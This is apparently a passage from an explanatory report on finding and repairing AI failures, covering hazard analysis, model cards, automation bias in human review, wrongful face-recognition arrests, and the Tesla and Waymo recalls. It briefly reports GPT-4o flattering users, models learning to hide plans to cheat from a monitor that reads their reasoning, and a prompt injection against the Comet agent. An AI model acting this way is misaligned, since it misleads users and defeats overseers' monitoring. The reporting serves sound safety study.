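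Between June and August 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. The interviewees mostly looked for harms by reading, brainstorming and running tests made for each project. The interviewer explained STPA and FMEA in about five minutes each, using a new surgical technique and a car tyre as examples, and discussed each method for another ten.

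The interviewees strongly agreed that such methods would give their work a useful structure, but many doubted that their companies would adopt them. A product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Companies reward product teams for launching products, and some ethics reviews were voluntary. People who found a problem often lacked the authority to delay a launch. Several wanted evidence that STPA worked before they would invest in it. These were first impressions from people with no background in safety engineering, most of them at large companies, so they are better evidence about the companies than about the methods.

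They also objected on technical grounds that both methods work best when the analysts know where and how people will use the product, and a general-purpose language model has countless uses. This is a serious problem for the provider, but less so for a deployer. A clinic that buys an AI scribe knows its own rooms, patients and routines, and could analyse what happens when the scribe adds an invented sentence to a record.

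Both interview studies date from 2022, and neither can show what share of teams does hazard analysis. In 2025, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* still recommended that AI companies without a structured method try STPA on a small scale, with one or two people starting on a single danger. Someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks.

Now that a language model can draft a hazard analysis in minutes, many teams should start doing them if time and skill were the main obstacles, but little will change if companies mainly lack a reason to. People interviewed by Martelaro and colleagues said that formal analysis was mainly found where regulations required it, as in aerospace and finance, which suggests that having a reason matters. Regulation may not fully explain the difference, because aerospace firms also employ trained safety engineers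 and build machines that can obviously kill people.

For the same reason, it is hard to say how much harm the analysis would prevent. Rismani and colleagues note that safety engineering has greatly reduced accidents in aerospace and medical devices. But they add that new regulations and changes in how companies worked accompanied its adoption in industries such as medical devices and cars, so nobody can credit the method with the whole improvement. The analysis would probably have helped in some of the cases that Raji and colleagues collected. An engineer applying the checklist to Nest's smoke detector would have had to ask what happens if somebody's movements silence the alarm during a fire. The analysis would have helped much less with the British police forces' face searches, because police leaders already knew about the bias.

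### Fairness toolkits

A *fairness toolkit* is software that compares how a model treats different groups of people and sometimes adjusts the model to narrow the gap. It covers a small part of what a hazard analysis does, but it produces a number, and a programmer can run it alone. A toolkit run on Whisper's results would show that the model invents text somewhat more often for speakers with aphasia, but not whether that gap matters or what happens to a patient whose record contains an invented sentence.

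*Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) reports on an anonymous survey and on sessions in which practitioners thought aloud while using toolkits. Watching people work can reveal difficulties that they would forget to mention in an interview. The participants needed more help with two tasks that STPA requires from the start: relating fairness problems to the setting in which people would use the model, and discussing the results with colleagues who were not programmers.

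A toolkit also depends on data that a company may not have. To compare error rates between groups, developers must know which group each person in the test data belongs to, and a researcher told Rismani and colleagues that this information is often difficult to collect. A program manager they interviewed described teams that worked without guidance and did not know what was "fair enough" or whether they would be liable if they got it wrong.

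*From Expectation to Habit* (2024) found that software practitioners' adoption of these toolkits depended on whether they expected the toolkit to improve their work and whether using it had become a habit. The study suggests that workshops should stress practical benefits, because colleagues' example and outside support appear to have little effect on adoption. It also proposes adding fairness checks to the automatic tests that run whenever a programmer changes the code, which would fit the pace of software development much better than a spreadsheet does. But adopting a toolkit does not ensure that it prevents harm, since an automatic check can compare the wrong groups for years without anyone reconsidering it.

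### What model cards and transparency indexes leave blank

When a provider finds a hazard, deployers and outside auditors need to know about it, and model cards are meant to document it for them. Few of the cards that Rao and colleagues found on Hugging Face in 2024 had a completed section on risks, but popular models do better. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the site's 500 most downloaded open-weight foundation models, which users can run on their own machines, in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had fields about safety.

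Many of those fields contained only general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content". Such warnings are of little use to a hospital, which needs to know what the developers tested, what went wrong and under which conditions. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports the same pattern in 100 model cards. Many mentioned safety tests, bias and limitations, but few described them in any depth.

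Chae and colleagues also counted safety-related words in each card. The count depended mostly on who had made the model, and was high for Meta and Google and low for Alibaba's Qwen models. It was almost unrelated to how many people downloaded the model. Word count is a poor measure of quality, since a card can repeat "bias" ten times without reporting any tests. Still, if users usually chose models with thorough safety information, popular models would probably have higher counts.

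Most of these documents cover the model and leave out the rest of the product. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), even most system cards omit details such as who can log in, what the system records and how it separates one user's data from another's. A team that follows these documents will look for hazards in the model, as many of the teams in the interviews already did.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows where disclosure stops at 13 large developers. The entries in this table correspond roughly to the steps of a hazard analysis:

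| What the company disclosed about its main model | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of tests of what the model can do | 12 |
| The risks it considered | 9 |
| The safeguards it trained into the model | 8 |
| Which safeguard addresses which risk | 5 |
| Results of risk tests done before release | 4 |
| Results of tests of how well the safeguards work | 3 |
| Tests of the safeguards that an outsider could repeat | 0 |

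Most companies describe what could go wrong with their models, but few report whether their safeguards work. The index measures only what companies disclose, so some may have run good tests without publishing the results. An outside auditor is then in much the same position as if they had run none. Only IBM published a test of its model's risks in enough detail for others to repeat it.

The index suggests that companies publish ability tests because good results attract customers, and withhold risk tests because bad results could be used against them in court. IBM's score of 95 out of 100 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask harder questions because they take on some of the risk. But Amazon, which the index puts in the same group, scored only 39, so having business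 customers does not guarantee a high score.

The gaps are at least as wide for agents. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. They checked eight subjects related to safety for each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Only Anthropic's Claude Code had information on all eight subjects. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

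Only four agents had their own system card. The others had, at best, documents about the underlying model, although an agent's dangers also depend on its tools and permissions. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, works largely unsupervised once given a task, but Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of it as an agent. In 2025, security researchers showed that text hidden in a web page could give Comet commands, a type of attack that was already well known.

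Agents for businesses had the most blanks, with 66% of their safety entries empty, compared with 44% for agents built into chatbots. Many of these business products are kits that customers use to build their own agents. With HubSpot's Breeze, for example, a business fills in templates and can have the finished agent act automatically whenever its data changes. Neither HubSpot nor its customers can do a complete hazard analysis alone, because HubSpot cannot foresee everything customers will build and customers cannot examine the OpenAI models inside. HubSpot leaves most agent-specific safeguards to the customer, who has the least information about how the model fails.

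## Human reviewers as the last check on an output

Like HubSpot, many providers leave the customer to supply the last safeguard, which is often a person who looks at each output before anyone acts on it. A company can then sell a product it knows makes mistakes, on the understanding that the customer will catch them.

How well human review works depends on the catch rate, $c$ in the earlier formula for expected harm. If doctors catch half of a transcription tool's errors instead of 95%, ten times as many errors enter the record. A provider can measure its tool's error rate before release, but the catch rate depends on who reads the notes, how much time they have, and what they can compare the notes with.

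### Why reviewers miss errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. One cause is that errors are rare, so reviewers come to expect a correct answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the rating they were shown was correct, but 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

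Frequent false alarms can also lead a reviewer to stop checking. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from 1982, often stopped with an unexplained error message, and the operator had to press a key to continue. Mikey Dickerson, an engineer, writes in Military Times that operators did this dozens or hundreds of times a day, so the key press no longer meant that anyone had checked anything. Six patients received overdoses, and three died.

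Time pressure makes the problem worse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises earlier research on pilots, doctors and soldiers, which found that people are especially likely to skip an independent check when they have a lot else to think about. The paper also argues that language models' fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible. That is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested it directly.

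A reviewer may also have nothing to check the output against. If a clinic doesn't keep the recording of a visit, a doctor who reads the AI scribe's note that evening can only rely on memory and judge whether the note sounds right. Invented sentences often do. Even when evidence is available, reviewers don't always check it. Many of the lawyers who filed invented citations could have looked them up in a minute.

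### Experiments with doctors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 participants, all doctors in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to judge their answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three of the cases. After adjustment, this group's diagnostic score was 14 percentage points lower than that of the group whose advice had no planted errors.

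If the three altered cases account for the whole gap, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. But this comparison of bad advice with good advice does not show how the doctors would have scored without advice, so part of the gap may come from good advice raising one group's scores.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) compared people's performance with and without an AI system. They asked 48 participants to classify recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from the system, which the researchers described as 96% accurate. The participants classified the same ten recordings four times, in a different order each time, while the system's accuracy dropped from 90% to 60%, 50% and then zero. The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%, and once the system began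 to fail, they did worse with it than people did alone. Only 12.5% said afterwards that they had noticed a decline, rising to 37.5% when the researchers asked them directly about changes in the system.

Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the system's. Safety researchers have recommended this technique, *cognitive forcing*, because it makes people examine the evidence first. It didn't help in this study, where this group got 52% right in the last round, compared with 65% for those who saw the system's answer first. Their initial answers were as accurate as before, but they then changed many correct ones. Their confidence in themselves had also dropped before their trust in the system did. The study exaggerates the problem in some ways, because more than a third of the participants were final-year medical students and few real products would decline to zero,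 though a slower decline might be harder to notice.

Advice from a mostly correct system can prevent more errors than it causes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Some of the gain may have come from thinking about the questions twice, since no group reconsidered its answers without the AI.

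The sources were supposed to let doctors check the answer. They made good advice more persuasive, but they did the same for bad advice:

| Situation | A source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 | 17 of 50 |
| Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 | 23 of 25 |

The difference in the bottom row is large, even though the numbers are small. A reviewer may stop checking after seeing a source that looks relevant, even if it does not support the answer.

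### Interfaces that help reviewers

Extra information helps reviewers most when it directs their attention to the outputs that are likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which contained planted errors in three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for its advice on each case. Three language models from different families produced the ratings. This group scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw the advice alone, though the estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The method will fail when the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

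Other additions mainly change how much people trust the system. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants with one interface followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the incorrect advice. Those with another interface followed 77.4% of the correct advice and overrode 35.4% of the incorrect advice. They followed more advice of both kinds and were no better at telling correct advice from incorrect. *From model failure to system harm* cites an earlier trial with 457 clinicians in which biased AI advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and pictures meant to explain the advice did not significantly reduce this loss.

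Specialists sometimes resist AI errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI help for lung pathologists in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Adopting its error did harm in 12 readings, only a tenth of those the AI got wrong. This was 0.2% of all readings, mostly because the AI was so seldom wrong. Dermatologists can even be too sceptical. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The paper contrasts them with 223 dermatologists in another study, who relied little on AI advice of any kind. A single catch rate for "human review" would therefore mean little.

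Another option is to let the person decide and have the AI check. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a tool warned clinicians of possible errors during real patient visits. Over time, clinicians who had the tool triggered fewer serious warnings in the first place, which suggests they were learning from it. However, the clinicians who left the most serious warnings unresolved got worse again near the end of the study, so some may have stopped paying attention.

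### Arrests after face-recognition matches

In a face search, police submit a picture of a suspect, and the software returns the most similar faces from a database. The suspect may not be in the database. If the software returns several candidates, at most one of them can be the suspect.

Police have long had instructions to treat a match only as a lead. A letter from the American Civil Liberties Union of Maryland quotes the warning an officer in New Jersey received: "INVESTIGATIVE LEAD, NOT PROBABLE CAUSE TO MAKE AN ARREST". In most of the wrongful arrests known at the time of the letter, around 2024, officers had seen a similar warning.

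Police often then showed the match to a witness in a photo lineup. The witness is likely to repeat the software's mistake, because the software has picked out someone who resembles the culprit more than the other people in the lineup do. The lineup is therefore not an independent check on the match. Yu and Wessler, two ACLU lawyers, attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to such lineups. In Robert Williams's case in Detroit, the person who picked his photo had not been present at the theft, according to the local news site BridgeDetroit.

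In other cases an officer only compared two pictures. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail for bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had sent a picture of the suspect to an email list, and someone on it ran a face search and replied with her name. Detectives in one county heard that the name came from face recognition, but not who had done the search or how. Detectives in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her. They thought the pictures looked alike and did not ask whether she had been in Maryland.

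A judge who signs an arrest warrant is also a reviewer, but sees only what the police submit. Police arrested Robert Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a Florida restaurant. ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) says that they did not tell the court that he lived more than 300 miles away, that an employee had called the suspect a regular, or that licence-plate readers had not recorded Dillon's car nearby. The ACLU represents Dillon, so this is one side's account. In Kentucky, police wrongly arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge saw "good reason" to think that the court would not have issued a warrant if police had given a fuller account.

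As of June 2026, the ACLU knew of 15 such arrests in the United States. Osorio's appears to be a sixteenth, since the ACLU did not list Kentucky among the states where they occurred. Counts vary with the criteria used. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine as of March 2026, and the OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) gave at least eight as of January 2025. The rising total does not prove that such arrests are becoming more common, because some become widely known only years later, as Kimberlee Williams's 2021 arrest did. In the 14 cases that Yu and Wessler list, there were between one and three arrests each year from 2019 to 2025. Nobody knows how many other cases never became public, or how many searches police made.

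Detroit is the best test of whether stricter rules help. Its 2019 policy already said that a facial-recognition match could never be the sole basis for an arrest, yet police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 and Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, in 2023. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, according to the ACLU of Michigan, police may no longer arrest someone based on a match followed by a lineup, or hold a lineup without independent evidence against the person.

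No later wrongful arrest by Detroit police appears on Yu and Wessler's list. But the department's searches also fell from about 100 in 2023 to 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, and only one of those nine produced a lead. With so few searches, wrongful arrests would probably have become rarer even if officers checked matches no better than before. The department told BridgeDetroit that it has no data on how many searches led to arrests. The rules may have worked mainly by discouraging face searches. Merely telling officers to treat matches as leads seems to do less, since Osorio's local police had exactly that policy, according to his complaint.

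### The Uber test car

The same weakness can be fatal when the reviewer has only seconds to act. In 2018, Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found from the car's data that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

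Uber had turned off the car's factory-installed emergency braking during tests and relied on the driver to step in. The driver had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

The investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its drivers, and a lack of measures against the complacency that sets in when a car mostly drives itself. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Uber could have learned from the cameras pointed at its drivers that its last safeguard was not working. The carmakers that later recalled driver-assistance software over inattentive drivers also had ways to find out that drivers were not paying attention.

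### When less review did no visible damage

Evidence from programming suggests that human review can shrink without an obvious rise in failures. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff to double their output with AI, measured in *pull requests*, or proposed code changes. Among the 564 developers with enough data, the monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

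The number of changes more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew much more slowly. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. As a result, roughly nine times as many changes had no human review. AI reviewers covered 84% of changes by the end. Yet the share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly.

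Human reviewers are paying less attention to code, too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024. For changes made without AI, they wrote 46% as many as in that earlier period.

The revert rate may have stayed steady because the AI-written code was good, because the automatic reviewers caught what people used to catch, or because human reviewers never caught much of what leads to a revert. Any of these would be a reason to worry less about the missing reviews. None of them applies easily to medicine or policing, where nobody can undo a missed diagnosis or six months in jail.

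Reverts also capture only some failures. Someone has to notice the fault, trace it to a particular change, and decide to undo the change instead of patching it. Reverts therefore miss security holes that nobody has found, and code that works today but that no employee understands well enough to repair. The number of reverts can also grow even if the share of changes reverted stays stable. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while changes per developer rose 1.8-fold.

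Developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change, which is reassuring. But bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than changes overall, and the company's data could not show whether those fixes repaired old defects or new ones that AI had introduced.

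## Detecting, reporting and repairing failures after release

Repairing a failure in a machine-learning product usually takes more work than undoing a code change. The people responsible have to notice the failure, find the cause, make a fix, check that the fix works, and tell others who may have the same problem. If they stop early, the failure can return even though everyone involved believes it is fixed.

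### From a failure to a lasting repair

Suppose a lender uses a model to decide who gets a loan, and after the lender redesigns its application form, the model begins to underrate self-employed people. A crash would set off an alarm, but the model still returns a score for every applicant. The lender discovers a wrongful approval when the borrower stops paying, perhaps a year later. But this fault mostly causes wrongful refusals, which never show up in the lender's repayment records because refused applicants have no loan to repay.

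The lender could watch a measure it can see sooner, such as the share of self-employed applicants it approves. A sudden drop would be a reason to investigate, though a recession could also cause one. A better test is to lend to a few randomly chosen applicants the model rejected and see how many repay. That costs money, and in other fields the equivalent may be unacceptable. When doctors treat a patient because of a sepsis alert, nobody learns what would have happened without treatment, and a hospital can't withhold care to find out.

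To find the cause of a failure, an investigator needs to know what the system received, which version was running and what it did. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers and deployers of agents keep activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools it used, and give investigators access on request. Public incident databases rarely contain these records, partly because they can be private. Without them, failures with different causes can look the same. In one of the paper's examples, a customer-support agent normally looks up a person's order before giving advice, but gives generic advice when the order database refuses further requests. An investigator who saw only the answer might blame the model, but could trace the problem to the database with a log of the failed request.

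Even the provider may be unable to identify the cause of a failure. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, the model began to flatter users excessively. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's explanation that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, "may have played a part" in combination. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. That cause was easier to find because somebody had edited the chatbot's standing instructions, which people can read.

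OpenAI could restore the previous version of GPT-4o without knowing exactly what had gone wrong. A company that rents a model over the internet has fewer options, since the provider may have withdrawn the old version. The company can rewrite its instructions to the model, add a filter, or stop using the model for the task that went wrong.

Checking the fix is hard when failures are rare. Suppose a system used to fail once in 1,000 uses. If its failure rate $p$ has not changed, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent uses is $(1-p)^n$. For that chance to fall below 5%, the team needs

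$$n > \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p},$$

or about 3,000 uses without a failure, before it can be fairly confident that the fix helped. It also has to know the true answer in each of those uses. If it learns the truth in only one case out of ten, it needs about 30,000 uses, and the cases it learns about have to be typical of the rest. A team that kept the input that caused the failure can rerun it at once, but a correct answer then shows only that the system handles that input.

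A fix can also hide a failure. Ezell and colleagues describe research in which developers penalised a model for planning to cheat in its written reasoning. Strong penalties can teach a model to leave such plans out of its reasoning and cheat anyway. A monitor that reads the reasoning would then detect less cheating, even if the model cheated just as often.

All the steps get harder if the provider changes the model underneath an application. The deployer's results may get worse when it has changed nothing itself, which makes the cause harder to find. It may be unable to reproduce the failure on the new version, and instructions it reworded for the old model may not work on the new one. If an application has run 3,000 times without a failure but the model changed after the first 2,000, only the last 1,000 runs are evidence of how the current model behaves. Other deployers who hear about the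 failure may not know whether they are running the version that had it. A deployer can often ask for a version that won't change, which solves most of these problems until the provider retires that version.

### Failures that set off no alarm

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, studied how long such failures last in products that combine several AI components. A typical product of this kind searches a company's documents and passes the results to a language model, which writes an answer. They analysed 150 incident reports. Of these, 97 came from public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies that reported anonymously on the years 2024 and 2025. Two researchers sorted the incidents by where the failure began:

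| Where it began | Incidents | A common form |
|---|---|---|
| Document search | 38 | The search index is out of date |
| Language model | 31 | The model makes things up when it gets poor documents |
| Tools | 29 | One slow service holds up the rest |
| Coordination of the parts | 28 | The system retries a failed step forever |
| Connections between parts | 24 | Data changes form on the way from one part to another |

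In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong outputs that passed every routine check. People took an average of 4.2 days to detect these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

One company's document search failed unnoticed for nine days, until a user complained. The software turned each document and each question into a list of numbers, then looked for documents whose numbers resembled those of the question. A scheduled job began using a new model to convert the documents, while the questions still went through the old one. The average similarity score fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The search still returned the usual number of documents, but most were now irrelevant, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them.

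The true delay for silent failures is probably longer than 4.2 days, and a delay that short would be very unusual in a case like the lender's. Paul and Nandy included only incidents with a documented cause, which leaves out every failure that nobody noticed or could explain. They also required that the incident had affected users or set off an alarm that called out an engineer. The 51% is not a reliable estimate for AI products in general, because the open-source reports came mostly from users of two popular toolkits and the company reports from a small number of organisations.

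Some of these failures are easy to detect once a team knows to look for them. Paul and Nandy built a test system and deliberately introduced 23 faults, one for each type of failure in their catalogue. They added checks between the parts, including one that raised an alarm if the average similarity of the documents fell below 0.62. That check would have caught the nine-day failure as soon as the score dropped to 0.41. The checks caught 73% of silent failures and typically added about an eighth of a second to each answer. The researchers chose the faults themselves and used only one system, so the checks might do worse against a fault nobody had thought of. But difficulty is a weak reason for a team to leave out checks for failures already in the catalogue.

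Complaints remain an important way to find failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automatic monitors reported the rest. But complaints depend on users recognising an error. Someone given a wrong answer about a company's refund policy may find out later, but a self-employed person whom a lender wrongly turns down can't tell from the refusal that it was a mistake.

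### How prepared companies are

Surveys suggest that AI failures are common and that many companies have no set way to handle them. In a 2026 survey of businesses by BSI, the British standards body, 75% had experienced an AI failure in the past year and 38% had a programme for governing their use of AI (*Human by Design*, 2026). Mills (2026), in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*, adds that 47% had a formal process for managing AI incidents. If the 75% and 47% figures cover the same businesses, at least 28% of them had a failure and no formal process, because 75% and the 53% without a process add up to 128%.

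The figure for incident processes may have improved. In BSI's 2025 survey, only 29% of those surveyed had a process for managing AI incidents in a timely way, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *BSI Warns of Looming AI Governance Crisis*. But the two descriptions differ, since a formal process can be slow. "AI failure" could also mean anything from a silly answer to a leak of customers' data. And BSI certifies companies' management of AI, so it benefits if they feel unprepared.

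Having a process doesn't mean that people can carry it out. Mascellino (2026), in *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*, reports that 71% of organisations had never practised responding to an AI incident. ISACA, an association for people who work in IT security and auditing, asked its European respondents how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Of these respondents, 59% did not know, and only 21% said half an hour or less. These delays add to the days it takes to notice a silent failure.

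Senior managers often hear about the problems. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a survey, commissioned by IBM, of 3,221 executives at large employers in Europe, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In the previous year, 80% had seen an AI incident reach their board or top management, and 40% of those said that the organisation had changed its AI policy in response. The organisations of the other 60% may still have fixed the fault, because an engineer can repair a faulty filter without anyone rewriting a policy. Senior managers' ignorance could explain why failures recur in these organisations only if they heard that something had gone wrong but not why.

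### Tesla's recall of two million cars

Surveys cannot show whether a particular repair worked, but road safety regulators can sometimes find out because they collect crash reports and may test the repaired product themselves.

In August 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began to investigate Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, after a series of crashes into stopped emergency vehicles. It eventually reviewed 956 crashes up to August 2023 and found that in at least 13 fatal ones, drivers had apparently misused the system in ways that Tesla could have foreseen. The weakness of Tesla's check on drivers' attention was already well known. Accident investigators had criticised it after a fatal crash in Florida in 2016.

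In December 2023 Tesla agreed to recall about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, although it disputed NHTSA's analysis. Tesla sent the repair over the internet, so owners did not have to visit a garage. The new software made warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver switched on automatic steering, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

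In April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation and opened another into whether Tesla's recall had worked. Cars with the new software had continued to crash, and in May the agency counted 20 such crashes. Its own tests of repaired cars had also raised concerns. It told Tesla that it could not identify a difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began and how they escalated. Part of the repair also required the owner to opt in, and the driver could easily reverse it.

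The crash counts alone are weak evidence about the repair. The 956 crashes happened over several years and include many that NHTSA set aside as irrelevant or poorly documented, while the 20 happened within a few months. Comparing them would require knowing how far people drove with Autopilot on in each period. Even a repair that halved the risk would leave some crashes. The tests are better evidence because they compare the same warnings before and after the update and do not depend on how much people drove.

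NHTSA had not announced a conclusion by late 2025, about two years after the recall. Tesla could send a repair to two million cars within weeks, but if NHTSA's first impression was right, the one it sent was too weak or too easy to turn off. Other carmakers already used cameras to check whether drivers were looking at the road, and some Teslas also had a camera facing the driver. A stricter system might have annoyed drivers, which would be a commercial reason for a mild repair, but NHTSA's findings do not show why Tesla chose the one it did.

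### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop when a school bus turns on its red lights and extends its stop sign. In September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around it while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, which had cameras on its buses, then reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed the buses 19 times since the school year began in August.

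Waymo changed its software and said every affected car had the update by 17 November. In December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles to cover this change. But the district said five of the 19 violations it had recorded happened in November, after Waymo told it about software changes, and it recorded more in December and January. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own inquiry. Nobody is known to have been hurt in these violations.

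The five November violations do not by themselves prove that the update failed, because some cars may not have had it yet. Those in December and January are stronger evidence, since Waymo had updated the whole fleet by then. They show that the repair was incomplete, though it may still have reduced violations. Nineteen violations in about 13 weeks is roughly three every two weeks. At that rate, two weeks would pass without a violation about 5% of the time, so two weeks of ordinary school days without one would have been just enough to suggest an improvement.

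Waymo was better placed than most deployers to repair the failure. It ran the cars itself, could update all of them, and had two federal agencies and a school district watching. The district's cameras also showed quickly whether a car had committed a violation, whereas the lender in the earlier example would have to wait to learn the true outcome, or might never learn it. The violations continued anyway, which suggests that the problem was technically difficult and that Waymo could not fix the software at once. However, the district had also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were getting on and off buses. Doing so would almost certainly have prevented the violations while engineers worked on the software, but Waymo would have lost several hours of business a day. It judged that cost too high and declined.

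### Why a reported response is no proof of repair

Few failures get as much follow-up as Tesla's and Waymo's. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) investigates what usually happens after an incident. The study used 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's monitor, each with one news article. A language model extracted the responses mentioned in each article and sorted them into 32 types. The model found no response for 2,803 entries, and a technical error removed nine more, leaving 6,893.

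The shares below are based only on entries that reported some response. Each range gives the lowest and highest shares across the three databases. An entry can count in more than one row.

| Reported response | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| A court, the police, a government or a regulator acted | 33.5–44.6% |
| Somebody investigated the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Somebody restricted, suspended or withdrew the system | 19.5–25.2% |
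| Somebody paid compensation or limited sales | 12.6–15.8% |
| The organisation denied responsibility or avoided responding | 3.3–4.4% |

Popchanovska and colleagues call the third row "corrective". It covers limits on what the system does or where people use it, while technical changes such as retraining belong to other types. Companies may therefore have corrected more than a fifth to a quarter of failures. They also make many repairs without telling the press, whereas a lawsuit is public and makes a good story. The denial figure is probably too low as well, because a company that stays silent gives journalists little to write about.

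The timing of the articles also matters, because for the AI Incident Database the researchers used the first report linked to each incident. An article written the day after a crash cannot mention a repair the company makes six months later, or the failure of that repair a year later. An article about Tesla's December 2023 recall would count as a report of a response, and its label would stay the same whatever NHTSA concluded afterwards.

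A reported response can also fall short of a repair if the article describes only a promise, or if the response does not last. After Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer false information about bereavement fares, the airline said it would update the chatbot, but that does not establish that the chatbot now answers correctly. CNET, a technology news site, told its staff one January that it would stop using AI to write articles, after many of the AI-written articles turned out to contain errors. By February it was reportedly preparing to use the tool again.

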